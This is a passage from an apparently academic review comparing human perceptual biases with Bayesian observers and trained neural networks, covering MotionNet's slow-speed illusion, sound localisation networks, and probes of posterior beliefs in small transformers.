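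Rideaux and Welchman then tested the network on patterns that vision scientists show to people and that were not in its training set. Its estimate of a drifting pattern's speed fell as the contrast fell. For a narrow rhombus, it estimated horizontal motion at high contrast and diagonal motion at low contrast. The network also reproduced the barber-pole illusion, in which stripes that move sideways seem to travel upwards.

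### How the network acquired the illusion

Each unit in MotionNet adds a fixed number, the offset, to the weighted sum of its inputs. Low contrast shrinks the weighted inputs but not the offset, so the offset has more influence on the unit's output. MotionNet's offsets favoured slow speeds.

A simplified network with two output units, "slow" and "fast", shows the effect. Suppose a fast pattern at full contrast contributes 5 to the fast unit and 3 to the slow unit, and the slow unit has a fixed offset of 1. The totals are 5 for fast and 4 for slow, so the network's output is "fast". At a fifth of the contrast, the contributions shrink to 1 and 0.6 but the offset stays at 1, so the totals are 1 and 1.6 and the output is "slow".

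Training produced these offsets because, when a window moves across a photograph, slow sequences have slightly lower contrast than fast ones, measured across space and time together. Neighbouring points in a natural image tend to be similar in brightness, and a slow window covers much the same points from one frame to the next, so brightness varies less over the whole sequence. In 5,000 sequences that Rideaux and Welchman sampled, the correlation between speed and contrast was only 0.19, but a network can reduce its error by exploiting even a weak regularity.

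To test this explanation, they changed the training sequences and trained new networks, ten for each change:

| Change to the training sequences | Result |
|---|---|
| Slow sequences have higher contrast than fast ones | The illusion reverses: estimated speed rises at low contrast |
| Blurred images, in which neighbouring points are more alike | Offsets favour slow speeds more strongly |
| Sharpened images, in which neighbouring points are less alike | Offsets favour slow speeds less strongly |
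| Twice as many slow speeds as fast ones | Estimated speed still falls at low contrast |
| Twice as many fast speeds as slow ones | Estimated speed still falls at low contrast |

The reversal is the most convincing of these results because it shows that the link between speed and contrast caused the network's illusion. Experimenters could not run the same test on people, since they could not raise someone in a world where that link was reversed.

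The networks trained on unequal numbers of slow and fast sequences are weaker evidence about people. A prior should matter most when the evidence is noisy, but Rideaux and Welchman describe no random noise in the network's images or units. A faint pattern was therefore not unreliable for MotionNet as it is for a person, whose neurons respond variably. The imbalance was also mild compared with later estimates of the human prior, in which probability falls roughly in inverse proportion to speed. This would make the slowest speed in MotionNet's range almost five times as probable as the fastest.

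### MotionNet as a Bayesian observer

MotionNet learned by minimising cross-entropy. The ideal output under that loss is a posterior whose prior is the distribution of training examples, which was flat over speeds. But contrast is also evidence about speed, and a Bayesian observer would use it.

Suppose that slow and fast sequences are equally common, and that 60 per cent of the slow ones and 40 per cent of the fast ones have low contrast. Given only its contrast, a low-contrast sequence has a posterior probability of 0.6 of being slow, and a high-contrast one 0.4. If fast sequences are twice as common as slow ones, these probabilities fall to 0.43 and 0.25. Low contrast still shifts the estimate towards slow motion, as it did in the networks trained mostly on fast sequences. An observer who knew how contrast varies with speed in natural images would therefore have the illusion without expecting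 slow motion in general.

MotionNet's offsets also enter the calculation as a prior would. The network's last step turns each output unit's total into a probability by exponentiating it and dividing by the sum of the exponentiated totals. Adding 1 to a unit's total therefore multiplies its odds by e, or about 2.7. In the simplified network, the inputs alone give odds of 7.4 to 1 for "fast" at full contrast and 1.5 to 1 at a fifth of full contrast. With the offset, the odds become 2.7 to 1 for "fast" at full contrast and 1.8 to 1 for "slow" at low contrast. Like the 2002 explanation, the network combines a fixed bias towards slow speeds with evidence that weakens as contrast falls.

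Rideaux and Welchman accept that their result fits a Bayesian formulation. They object that earlier models were "premised on the wrong source of prior knowledge": the models attributed the preference to how often different speeds occur, when it could come from the structure of still images.

### The test on eight people

The two explanations make different predictions when a pattern becomes harder to judge without becoming fainter. A general expectation of slow motion should have more influence whenever the evidence is unreliable, while a preference that comes from the link between speed and contrast should have more influence only when contrast is low.

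Eight people each judged about 1,500 times which of two patches of drifting stripes moved faster on average. The patches appeared for 0.7 seconds on either side of a central dot. One always had a contrast of 0.5 and a steady speed. The other was either the same kind of pattern, a fainter one with a contrast of 0.1, or one whose speed varied randomly from frame to frame without changing the average.

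The faint patterns looked slower, as in earlier studies (p = 0.002), but the patterns with variable speed produced no detectable slowing (p = 0.18). People judged the variable patterns less consistently than the faint ones, so a general slow-speed prior should have reduced the perceived speed of the variable patterns more.

On its own, the failure to find slowing is weak evidence. Rideaux and Welchman chose the number of participants to detect an effect as large as the known effect of contrast. If the true effect of variable speed is the size they estimated, about half the standard deviation of the differences between people, a study of eight people would detect it only about a quarter of the time. A reasonably reliable test would need about 30 people. The direct comparison is better evidence, because low contrast slowed perceived speed significantly more than variable speed did (p = 0.008),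 even though low contrast caused less uncertainty.

A defender of the speed prior could still question whether variable speed creates the right kind of uncertainty. People may have measured each momentary speed quite precisely and then had trouble averaging, in which case the uncertainty arose after the prior had taken effect. Variable speed might also make a pattern look faster, which could cancel some of the slowing that the prior predicts. A larger study could check both possibilities by making the patterns unreliable in several ways, such as showing them more briefly.

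Mixing randomly moving dots into the pattern makes motion look slower, but this would be a less useful test. *Exploring and explaining properties of motion processing in biological brains* (Rideaux and Welchman, 2021) reproduced this illusion too, using a second network trained on equally common speeds. The network pooled all the dots, and the random ones lowered its speed estimate because their average velocity is zero.

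If the human result holds up, it refutes the claim that the low-contrast illusion comes from the distribution of speeds people have encountered. It does not refute the broader claim that people, like MotionNet, combine weak evidence with learned expectations.

### Other evidence on the speed prior

Zhang and Stocker (2022), in *Prior Expectations in Visual Speed Perception Predict Encoding Characteristics of Neurons*, make the strongest recent case for the slow-speed prior and cite MotionNet as a contrary result. They constrained the Bayesian model with efficient coding, the principle that a sensory system with limited capacity should represent common stimuli more precisely than rare ones. In their model, people measure each speed with a precision proportional to that speed's prior probability. The modeller can therefore no longer choose the prior and the likelihood separately, which removes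 much of the flexibility that critics of Bayesian models object to.

They refitted the choices of four people from Stocker and Simoncelli's experiment, 5,760 trials each. The model had ten adjustable parameters per person: three for the shape of the prior and one noise level for each of seven contrasts. The four estimated priors agreed closely, all falling roughly in inverse proportion to speed. In the older model, the exponent of this fall had varied tenfold between people.

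Zhang and Stocker then looked for the same prior in recordings from 480 neurons in the middle temporal area (MT) of macaque monkeys, a region specialised for motion. As speed increased, the precision of these neurons as a group fell at almost the same rate as the human priors. A model whose prior came from the monkey neurons predicted the human choices about as well as one that used each person's own fitted prior.

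The match is impressive because the researchers did not adjust the neural prior to fit the human data. But it does not settle the dispute with MotionNet. The experiment made patterns less reliable only by lowering their contrast, so a preference for slow speeds that comes from the speed–contrast link could produce much the same choices. The neurons represent slow speeds more precisely, but this implies that the brain expects slow speeds only if we assume efficient coding.

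That assumption may not hold for everything MT represents. *Transformations of sensory information in the brain suggest changing criteria for optimality* (2024) reports that neurons there depart from the same rule when they represent binocular disparity, the small difference between the two eyes' images that indicates depth. The paper suggests that a single area could follow different rules for different quantities. *Neural coding of multiple motion speeds in visual cortical area MT* (Huang, Ghimire and colleagues, 2026) reports that when two overlapping patterns both moved slowly but at different speeds, the neurons' responses leaned towards the faster one, whereas a simple preference for slow motion would suggest a bias towards the slower one.

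The environment seems to have roughly the right statistics. Salisbury, Palmer and Rieke (2025), in *A dynamic scale-mixture model of motion in natural scenes*, tracked points in 15 films of animals, plants and water. Most velocities were close to zero, with a long tail of fast ones. However, the cameras did not move, so the measurements leave out motion that people create by moving their eyes and heads.

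Experiments that change what people see provide more direct evidence that speed expectations come from experience. Seriès and Seitz describe one in which people watched a field of parallel lines over five days and judged which way it was moving. At low contrast, the lines seemed to move at right angles to their length more often than they really did. A slow-speed prior predicts this, because motion in that direction is the slowest that fits what the eye can see. One group practised with lines moving at 4 degrees per second and another at 8. In the group that saw the faster lines, the illusion faded and, after three days, reversed. The link between speed and contrast in photographs does not obviously explain this change.

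But in 2014, Sotiropoulos and two colleagues did not find a similar change in the illusion of speed. They showed six people fast patterns four times as often as slow ones, also over five days, and the effect of contrast on perceived speed did not change consistently. If a single prior causes both illusions, practice should have altered both.

The same study found a pattern that no single speed prior can explain. The illusion was weaker at high speeds when people compared patterns with contrasts of 3 and 15 per cent, but stronger when the contrasts were 15 and 95 per cent. In the Bayesian model, the slope of the prior at a given speed is the same for every contrast, so the illusion should change with speed in the same direction in both comparisons. The fit improved when the researchers added a model of how motion-sensitive filters in the brain respond to speed and contrast. A complete explanation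 may therefore need to include some of the brain's mechanism as well as a prior.

Other evidence suggests that priors about motion can match experience quite closely. When a person moves forward, images at the edge of vision flow outwards. Seriès and Seitz report that people often see stationary objects at the edge of vision as moving outwards, and see objects as stationary when they are moving inwards at up to 7 degrees per second. A Bayesian observer that expects outward motion in peripheral vision makes the same errors.

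Researchers have also proposed slow-speed priors for touch and hearing. Rapid taps at two places on the skin feel closer together than they are, and *A Bayesian Perceptual Model Replicates the Cutaneous Rabbit* (2007) attributes this to an expectation that objects move slowly across the skin. *No error on the side of safety* (Merz, Förster and colleagues, 2026) suggests a similar explanation for errors in judging the final loudness of a sound that grows louder or softer. The evidence for this is indirect, and the average error was almost the same for slow and fast changes.

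People probably have expectations about speed that experience can alter. It is less certain that these expectations cause the low-contrast illusion, because the experiment that best separates unreliability from low contrast had only eight participants.

### Orientation errors towards and away from the common case

More of MotionNet's filters also responded best to horizontal or vertical motion than to diagonal motion, as in the visual cortex of mice, although all eight directions were equally common in its training. This bias came from the edges in the training photographs, which are more often horizontal or vertical than diagonal. When Rideaux and Welchman trained a new network on the same photographs rotated by 45 degrees, more of its filters responded best to diagonal motion. When they trained a network on round dots, which have no orientation, the bias disappeared.

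The same statistics affect how people judge the orientation of still patterns. Seriès and Seitz describe a study that measured the orientations of edges in photographs and estimated people's priors from their choices between uncertain patterns. The two distributions matched, and people's judgements leaned towards horizontal and vertical. In other experiments, however, people err in the opposite direction and see a line slightly off vertical as more tilted than it is. This looks like evidence against a Bayesian observer, whose prior should pull judgements towards common orientations.

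Xue-Xin Wei and Alan Stocker proposed a Bayesian explanation of both errors in 2015, using the efficient-coding principle that Zhang and Stocker later applied to speed. Their model's prediction depends on whether the noise is in the image or in the observer's internal code. Suppose that edges become half as common with every 6 degrees of tilt away from vertical. If the image is noisy, a measurement of 8 degrees might be compatible with true tilts of 2, 8 and 14 degrees, with likelihoods in the ratio 1 to 2 to 1. The priors are in the ratio 4 to 2 to 1, so the posterior mean is 6 degrees, which is closer to vertical than the measurement.

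If the image is clear but the internal code is noisy, the estimate can move away from vertical. An efficient code has finer steps for common orientations, so that each step covers the same number of everyday edges. With this prior, one step leads from 3 to 8 degrees and the next from 8 to 21. If the code indicates 8 degrees but could be one step out in either direction, the posterior probabilities are ¼ for 3 degrees, ½ for 8 and ¼ for 21. The posterior mean is therefore 10 degrees, farther from vertical than 8. The prior is the same in both cases, but it has also shaped the code, so symmetrical internal noise produces lopsided uncertainty about the world.

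The random changes of speed in the MotionNet test were noise in the stimulus. In Wei and Stocker's theory, such noise should pull judgements towards the prior, so their more flexible observer does not obviously account for the result from the eight participants.

Wei and Stocker specified both the prior and the efficient code by hand. Jeon, Choi and Kwon (2025), in *Attractive and Repulsive Perceptual Biases Naturally Emerge in Generative Adversarial Inference*, trained a network to learn them from images. An encoder compresses a picture of a striped patch into a code of five numbers, and a generator turns such a code back into a picture. A discriminator receives a picture paired with a code and learns to tell whether the encoder or the generator produced the pair. The encoder and generator learn to make their pairs indistinguishable, and also to reconstruct the original picture. Networks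 that learn through this kind of contest are called generative adversarial networks.

The training set contained 20,000 patches, mostly close to horizontal or vertical, with varying amounts of visual noise. The trained encoder represented these common orientations more precisely, as efficient coding predicts. When a patch was very noisy, its reconstruction tended to be horizontal or vertical whatever its true orientation. When Jeon and colleagues instead added noise to the encoder's five-number code, the average reconstruction moved away from the nearest common orientation.

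The network thus learned a suitable code from examples, as an observer must in Wei and Stocker's theory, but its errors also depended on choices the researchers made. They added the internal noise after training, and the penalty they used to combine many noisy reconstructions into one estimate affected the size of the error away from common orientations. They compared the network with people only qualitatively, so it is not yet clear whether its errors are the same size as people's.

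Simpler networks can also learn efficient codes. Jeon and colleagues note that an earlier study found similar codes in an ordinary network trained to reconstruct images, but the codes became less efficient once training had fully converged. Some human errors may also arise after perception. *A linear perception-action mapping accounts for response range-dependent biases in heading estimation* (2025) applies Wei and Stocker's observer to people's judgements of their direction of travel. It adds a stage that converts the percept into a response, because people's errors depended on the range of answers available to them.

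### Locating sounds when the ideal observer is too complex

The ideal observer for a drifting pattern can be written in one line, but nobody can write down the one for locating a sound in an ordinary room. A sound from the left reaches the left ear slightly earlier and louder than the right, and the folds of the outer ear change its spectrum in a way that depends on the source's height. Walls add echoes from misleading directions, and other sounds mask parts of the signal. The ideal observer would need to know, for every possible position, the probability of the exact signals at both ears, averaged over all possible source sounds, rooms and background noises.

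In 2022, Andrew Francl and Josh McDermott instead published work that trained neural networks to locate sounds. They simulated a listener with human ears in virtual rooms with echoes and background noise, played natural sounds from known positions, and taught the networks to report those positions. This is another use of amortised inference, here replacing a calculation that nobody could carry out. If training works well, the network performs approximately as well as the ideal observer and can serve as the standard of comparison.

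Francl and McDermott's networks located sounds accurately in realistic conditions. The researchers then tested them in simulated versions of classic hearing experiments. Like people, the networks used differences in timing and loudness between the ears and the spectral changes that the outer ear causes, and they had difficulty when many sounds played at once. They also gave extra weight to the beginning of a sound, as people do when two clicks come from different places in quick succession and they hear both at the position of the first.

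To find out which features of the world had produced this behaviour, the researchers trained further networks in unnatural environments. One environment had no echoes, another had no background noise, and a third used artificial sounds instead of natural ones. These networks behaved less like people, and how they differed depended on what was missing. For example, a listener who had never encountered an echo would have no reason to favour the first click. In a room with echoes, the first sound to arrive gives the most reliable direction because it has usually taken the direct path.

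Kanwisher and colleagues recommend using networks this way to ask why minds work as they do, and MotionNet's reversed contrasts and rotated photographs served the same purpose. Researchers could also answer such questions with an ideal observer, but only if they could calculate it.

A trained network is a less reliable guide to ideal performance than an exact calculation. Mikulik and colleagues could check their networks against exact Bayesian solutions, but no exact solution exists for locating sound in a room. When a network and a person make the same error, the cause may be the difficulty of the problem or a limitation they happen to share. Francl and McDermott reduced the risk of confusing the two by using ten network designs, since a peculiarity of one design is unlikely to appear in all of them. However, all ten were convolutional networks, so a limitation common to such networks could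 still be mistaken for a property of the ideal observer.

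## Whether networks that answer like Bayesian observers compute probabilities inside

A network that gives the same answers as a Bayesian observer might compute a posterior each time, or it might reach those answers by a shortcut. To find out which, researchers can change the task after training and check whether the answers are still right, a test that also works with people. They can also record and alter the activity of the network's units, which is much harder in a human brain.

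### The transfer test

Maloney and Mamassian (2009), in *Bayesian decision theory as a model of human visual perception*, argued that near-optimal behaviour is only weak evidence that people perform Bayesian inference. They described a process that combines cues almost optimally but has little in common with Bayesian decision theory. As a stronger test, they proposed changing either the prior, the likelihood or the cost function after people have learned a task. An observer who stores the three separately can combine the new one with the two old ones and respond correctly straight away.

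The straight line fitted to pairs of stimulus and measurement in an earlier example would fail this test. After the noise doubles, it still gives an estimate of 66 for a measurement of 70, while the Bayesian estimate falls to 60. Its squared error, averaged over all stimuli, is then 68, compared with 50 for an observer who knows the new noise level.

Changing the payoff is just as revealing. Suppose the noise is still 5, but the penalty per unit is now three times as large for overestimating as for underestimating. The best answer is then the value with a quarter of the posterior below it. For a measurement of 70, the posterior has a mean of 66 and a standard deviation of about 4.5, so the best answer is about 63. Calculating this requires the width of the posterior, which the line does not provide.

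Maloney and Zhang (2010), in *Decision-theoretic models of visual perception and action*, report that people have passed several tests with new payoffs. In a 2008 experiment, people first practised reaching for a target in a specified time, which let them learn how variable their timing was. The experimenters then awarded 5 points for arriving in one time window and deducted 15 for arriving in another. The best plan was to aim away from the penalty window by an amount that depended on this variability. People's average times were close to the best possible for each of four arrangements of the windows, and did not obviously improve over trials. A simulated learner that adjusted its timing by trial and error produced similar averages, but each of its reaches depended on the previous ones, while people's did not.

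Mice did fairly well in a test with a changing prior. Food appeared either at one hopper after 3 seconds or at another after 6, and the mouse had to decide when to give up on the first. When the experimenters changed the proportion of short trials between sessions, the mice's switching times moved almost as they should, again with no visible gradual improvement. But people do not always succeed at such tasks. When they had to touch two targets within a time limit, they spent slightly longer on the first even when the second was worth five times as much.

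A person who seems to weigh prior and evidence correctly might instead have memorised answers for familiar situations. Kiryakova, Aston and colleagues (2020), in *Bayesian transfer in a complex spatial localization task*, tested this by having people combine priors they had learned with a likelihood they had never practised with, so they could not rely on memorised answers. Lin, Do and colleagues, in *Are we really Bayesian?*, also trained people to find hidden targets under priors of differing uncertainty, and found that they transferred this knowledge suboptimally. Human behaviour therefore gives some support to the idea that people store priors and payoffs separately, but not to the idea that they use them perfectly.

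### Reusing a hidden layer for a third cue

A network can pass some transfer tests without storing a prior or a likelihood, provided its input shows how reliable the evidence is. In *Efficient Probabilistic Inference in Generic Neural Networks Trained with Non-Probabilistic Feedback*, Orhan and Ma (2017) trained ordinary networks on nine tasks from perception research, including combining cues, tracking a moving quantity, searching for a target among distractors and deciding whether two signals had the same cause. The only feedback the networks received was the true value or the correct category.

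The networks received spikes from simulated sensory neurons, each of which fired most for its preferred stimulus value. A number called the gain raised or lowered the firing of a whole population from trial to trial. The firing was random, and more spikes meant a more precise estimate.

The bar held between finger and thumb shows how the number of spikes can encode reliability. Suppose each neuron's average response forms a bell curve around its preferred height, with a standard deviation of about 12.6 mm. If the visual neurons fire 40 spikes and their preferred heights, averaged over those spikes, are 55 mm, the visual estimate is 55 mm with a standard deviation of 2 mm. If the touch neurons fire 10 spikes and the same average is 51 mm, the touch estimate is 51 mm with a standard deviation of 4 mm. The average over all 50 spikes is 54.2 mm, which matches the Bayesian answer because the more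 reliable sense contributes more spikes.

Orhan and Ma's networks came close to optimal performance in all the tasks. In most of them, a comparison model that ignored differences in reliability did much worse. Adding two separate quantities was an exception, because the best answer does not depend on their reliability. The networks could also handle gains that were not in their training. One was trained on just 50 examples, in which both populations had the same gain, either 5 or 25. When tested with one gain up to five times the other, it shifted its weighting of the two populations in the right direction and by roughly the right amount. Its typical error was 10.9 per cent above the optimum.

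Orhan and Ma explain this limited transfer without appealing to a stored likelihood. Multiplying both gains by the same number leaves the correct answer almost unchanged, so some of the new conditions resembled the old ones. The network's inductive bias explains the rest of the transfer.

They also asked whether the hidden layer keeps information about uncertainty. Training on squared error rewards a network only for outputting the posterior mean, so it could discard the posterior's width. To test this, they took the hidden layer of a network trained on two cues, fixed its weights and connected it to a larger network that also received a third cue. They then trained the rest of the larger network to combine all three cues.

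The larger network can do this well only if the old layer provides more than a mean. Suppose the first two cues give 54.2 mm and the third indicates 60 mm with a standard deviation of 2 mm. The best combined estimate is 56.8 mm if the first two cues produced 50 spikes, but 58.8 mm if they produced only 10, because they should then get less weight. Orhan and Ma found that the larger networks performed near-optimally, and concluded that the hidden layers had largely preserved the posterior's width.

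### A network that copies its inputs

Kalburge and Lengyel (2025) point out a flaw in this argument in *When sufficiency is insufficient*. They replaced the trained hidden layer with one that only copied the spike counts, and the three-cue network worked equally well because its later layers could do all the necessary calculations from the copied spikes. The reuse test therefore shows that the information is available, but not that the hidden layer has calculated anything. Similarly, a scientist could decode a posterior from the eye's light receptors, even though they only register the image.

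They therefore also require the hidden activity to contain the information needed for the posterior and as little else as possible. In the bar example, the posterior depends only on the total number of spikes and the average preferred height. Thousands of firing patterns share the same two numbers. A layer that carried out the Bayesian calculation and kept only its result would respond identically to all of them, so nobody could work out from its activity which pattern had occurred.

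To measure both properties, Kalburge and Lengyel trained probes, which are small networks that read a chosen quantity from the activity of another network. They trained a posterior probe to recover the entire posterior distribution from the hidden layer, using about 200 to 300 narrow bins, and an input probe to reconstruct the original input. If the hidden layer is a good code for the posterior, the posterior probe should have a low error and the input probe a high one.

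They compared the trained networks with three baselines:

- The copying network preserves everything about its inputs.
- A probabilistic population code, built by hand, encodes the posterior and discards the rest of the input.
- A "mean-oracle" gives the correct posterior mean on every trial but always assumes the same width.

The first task was to combine two cues. The second, called coordinate transformation, was to estimate the sum of two different quantities, each with its own population of neurons. The brain does something like this when it adds the direction of the eyes to an object's position relative to the eyes. In both tasks, the posterior probe did reasonably well on the trained networks. But the input probe did about as well on them as on the copying network, so the hidden layers had reformatted their inputs without discarding much.

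A network can lose information about uncertainty while still giving good answers. This happened in networks that trained only on low gains and then had to handle higher ones. At first, the posterior was easy to decode from the hidden layer. As training continued, the hidden layer lost some of the information in the input, including information about the posterior's width, and by the end the networks resembled the mean-oracle.

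The third task, Kalman filtering, is to track a changing quantity from noisy measurements. In this experiment, each new value was 0.75 times the last plus a random change with a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.5. Suppose the current estimate is 2 with a variance of 0.4. The predicted next value is 1.5, with a variance of 0.75² × 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.725. If the next measurement is 2.5 and its noise variance is 0.25, the measurement gets a weight of 0.725 / (0.725 + 0.25), or 0.74, and the new estimate is 2.24. If the noise variance is 1.25, the weight falls to 0.37 and the estimate to 1.87. The optimal tracker can discard each measurement after using it, because the updated posterior contains everything relevant to the next step.

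The networks for this task had only 13 memory units for sequences of 40 measurements and were not given the noise level. They tracked the quantity accurately, and their memories lost some information about old measurements, but much less than the optimal tracker would lose. The posterior was also harder to decode from these memories than from either the copying network or the hand-built code, and it became harder to decode as training went on. Reducing the memory to five units, too few to store the measurements needed to reconstruct the posterior, did not produce a better code.

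Requiring a network to discard its input may be too strict, because an animal that throws away every detail irrelevant to one task may need those details for the next. Kalburge and Lengyel accept this and define a weaker standard, which allows extra details to remain as long as a linear probe can read out the posterior. Cue combination cannot test this standard, because the copying network meets it too. In coordinate transformation, the trained networks did better on it than the copying network but worse than the hand-built code, and the gap between linear and nonlinear probes was no smaller than in untrained networks. In Kalman filtering, there was little sign of a code that meets the weaker standard.

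The training also did not encourage these networks to form a compact posterior. Most had 200 hidden units for 100 inputs, enough to keep all the input information, and the squared error did not penalise them for keeping it. Shrinking the hidden layer for cue combination to as few as six units made performance much worse. These experiments show that near-optimal answers do not guarantee an internal posterior, but a different loss function or added noise might still encourage one.

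### Uncertainty from different sources

Lippl, Gerraty and colleagues (2024), in *Source Invariance and Probabilistic Transfer*, argue that most definitions of a probabilistic representation are untestable. One could infer a probability distribution from the firing of any neuron, so every neuron would count as representing probabilities. Requiring the animal's prior to be correct would not solve this problem, because a statistician with a false model still calculates with probabilities.

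They propose two tests instead. The first is whether the internal code for uncertainty stays the same when the source of the uncertainty changes. A pedestrian judging an approaching car may be unsure of its speed because of fog, darkness or a brief glance. If some neurons respond to fog but not to a brief glance, they represent visibility, which is only related to uncertainty. The second test is whether the code helps the animal learn new tasks.

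The first test could expose a copying network. Suppose a later layer learns to treat a low total spike count as high uncertainty. If the experimenter makes the evidence unreliable by moving the object randomly, the count may stay high, and the layer will then give the evidence too much weight. Rideaux and Welchman used the same logic in their variable-speed experiment on eight people, which made motion harder to judge without making the pattern fainter.

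This approach avoids the question of how much input a network may keep. But experimenters have to find several sources of uncertainty that affect the posterior equally, and to do that they need to know a lot about how the animal processes each one.

### Transformers on tasks with exact answers

Transformers, which Kalburge and Lengyel did not test, read a sequence of tokens, such as words or symbols, and keep a list of numbers for each one, called the residual stream. Each layer adds to these numbers. A layer can bring in information from earlier tokens through an operation called attention, in proportions that usually depend on what those tokens are. A final step converts the list into probabilities for the next token.

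The tasks that Agarwal and colleagues gave to small transformers allow an exact comparison. In their task of matching 20 symbols with 20 others, 21 − k equally probable partners remain for the next symbol after k − 1 revealed pairs. The remaining uncertainty, or entropy, is

H(k) = log₂(21 − k) bits

where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The uncertainty is 4.32 bits before any pair is revealed, 3.32 bits after 10 pairs, 2 bits after 16 and 1 bit after 18. The first pair removes only 0.07 bits, while the eighteenth removes 0.58.

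The best transformer's uncertainty differed from the correct value by an average of 0.003 bits on 2,000 new matchings. By comparison, a network that failed to rule out one used partner when only two were left would be wrong by 0.58 bits. Two distributions can have the same entropy but favour different answers, so the researchers also compared the full distributions and found that they agreed closely.

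The second task used hidden Markov models, in which an unseen state changes at random from step to step and each state produces visible symbols with its own probabilities. Each sequence came from a new five-state model and began with a description of that model. To predict the next symbol, the network had to update the probability of each state after every symbol. A transformer tuned for this task had an average error of 0.000075 bits on sequences of its training length. The error rose smoothly to 0.029 bits on sequences two and a half times as long.

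This task is closer to a transfer test than the matching task is, because the likelihoods change with every sequence while the weights stay fixed. The transformer could not succeed by memorising a single rule for weighing evidence. However, it had trained on models drawn from the same distribution, so the test models were new examples of a familiar kind.

Agarwal and colleagues also compared four network designs of similar size. One of them, Mamba, has a fixed-size memory, and the current input determines what it keeps.

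| Network | Matching: average error in bits | Hidden state: average error in bits | Recalling a target from its cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| Plain layered network | 1.85 | 0.40 | chance |

The researchers explain the pattern by what each task requires. Matching requires a network to accumulate evidence about something that does not change. The hidden-state task also requires it to carry beliefs forward as the state changes, and recall requires it to look up an earlier item. The researchers note that the rankings apply to their training methods and that better-tuned networks might do better.

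The LSTM's success at matching doesn't show that it considers whole matchings or multiplies a prior by a likelihood, because a network can produce the exact posterior by crossing off used partners and dividing the probability equally among the rest. Bayes' rule simplifies to this procedure here because every matching is equally probable beforehand and each observation either rules a matching out or does not.

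Agarwal and colleagues also found that removing any layer of the matching transformer raised the error more than tenfold. Late in training, the transformer's activity formed a smooth curve ordered by the amount of uncertainty. But uncertainty about a new symbol depends only on how many pairs the network has seen, so activity that tracked only the number of pairs would form the same curve. Lippl and colleagues raise this problem of distinguishing uncertainty from something related to it.

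The hidden-state task is more informative because its uncertainty rises and falls with the particular symbols. A linear probe explained 40 per cent of the variation in the correct uncertainty from Mamba's last layer, but almost none from the LSTM, which performed badly. Mamba's activity also formed five clusters, one for each hidden state. These results suggest that networks that perform the task well also encode beliefs about the hidden state, although the probe left most of the variation in uncertainty unexplained.

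### A map of beliefs in the residual stream

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) predicted the pattern of activity a transformer should develop if it tracks a posterior over hidden states. They too used hidden Markov models, but trained each transformer on only one.

One of their examples is a process that repeatedly produces 0, then 1, then a random binary digit. Suppose an observer starts reading at an unknown point, so each of the three positions in the cycle has a probability of 1/3. If the first digit is 1, it is twice as likely to be the fixed 1 as the random digit. The next digit therefore has a 2/3 probability of being random and a 1/3 probability of being the fixed 0.

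Two different beliefs can lead to the same immediate prediction. After reading 01, the observer knows that the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and that the one after it must be 0. After reading 10, the next digit is again equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the one after it is 1 with probability 3/4. A network trained only to predict the next digit still needs to distinguish these cases, because the correct predictions differ one step later.

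With three hidden states, every posterior is a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one state. For one process in the study, the possible posteriors form a fractal in this triangle. The researchers recorded the transformer's activity as 64 numbers per token. They used linear regression to find the flat projection of this activity that best matched the correct posteriors, and the projection reproduced the fractal.

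A flexible enough regression might find almost any shape, so Shai and colleagues ran several checks. The fractal emerged gradually during training. It also appeared when they fitted the regression to 20 per cent of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the posteriors among the input sequences, the fractal disappeared and every point moved to the middle of the triangle.

The researchers used a second process to test whether the transformer encodes beliefs or only next-token predictions. This process produces two random digits, followed by a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they are the same. It has 36 possible posteriors, many of which give the same next-token prediction. The researchers measured how far apart the transformer's activity was for each pair of posteriors. Distances between the correct posteriors explained 95 per cent of the variation in this measure,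 while distances between next-token predictions explained 31 per cent.

For this process, the researchers could decode the posteriors only by combining the activity of all the layers. The last layer alone was not enough, probably because it needs only the information for the immediate prediction.

Recovering a posterior with linear regression is a better test than recovering it with a powerful nonlinear probe, because a linear regression can do little calculation of its own. But in some tasks, including cue combination, a linear regression can recover the posterior even from a copy of the input. Shai and colleagues did not measure how much other information the network's activity contained, or alter the beliefs represented there to see whether the predictions changed accordingly.

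Yan and colleagues found a similar code for a different kind of uncertainty. Their transformers received sequences of rolls from loaded dice and had to infer which of the training dice was in use. Each die had its own direction in the activity of the middle layers. Early in a sequence, the activity was a weighted average of these directions, with weights close to the dice's posterior probabilities. In the earlier example of a fair and a biased coin, such a network's activity after two heads would be about 76 per cent of the way from the "fair" pattern to the "biased" one.

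The network could handle dice it had not trained on, but this code did not cover them. For those dice, the network relied on activity almost at right angles to the directions for the training dice. The code for known tasks also failed completely in a language of nested brackets, where no short summary of the recent past is enough to predict what follows.

### Changing the belief inside the network

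A probe can find a posterior that the network never uses. A better test is to change the supposed posterior and see whether the network's predictions change as Bayes' rule requires. In *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) ran this test on 45 transformers with 4,051 weights each.

The training data came in groups of three symbols, which stood for a cause and its two effects, such as rain, wet pavements and open umbrellas. The cause was present half the time, and each effect matched it with a fixed probability p. The network trained on three sets of symbols, called contexts, with p at 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9. It saw the symbols of each group in random order.

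The example is easiest to follow in log odds, because independent pieces of evidence add. With p at 0.8, a wet pavement gives odds of 4 to 1 for rain, or log odds of 1.39. If umbrellas are also open, the log odds double to 2.77, which is odds of 16 to 1 and a probability of 0.94. If the pavement is wet but the umbrellas are closed, the two observations cancel and the probability of rain is 0.5.

In one context, the researchers never trained the network to predict the cause from both effects, so it could do this only by applying what it had learned in the other two contexts. It did fairly well, with an error about ten times the overall average but far below that of a random baseline. It combined the evidence in the right direction, but it was less confident than it should have been when the two effects agreed.

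The researchers then found that attention roughly averages the activity for the two effects. If the effects agree, the average stays about where it was after one effect, and if they disagree, it returns to zero. The belief at this stage can therefore take only three values: for the cause, against it or neutral. It does not reflect whether the network has seen one effect or two.

The last step before the output supplies the missing strength by dividing the activity by its overall size. This size is smaller after two effects than after one because other parts of the activity partly cancel, so the division makes the same belief stronger. In the context with the untrained combination, the size shrank only 67 per cent as much as in the other contexts, which explains the lack of confidence. For example, if the log odds rose by a factor of 1.5 instead of 2, the probability of rain would be 0.89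 instead of 0.94.

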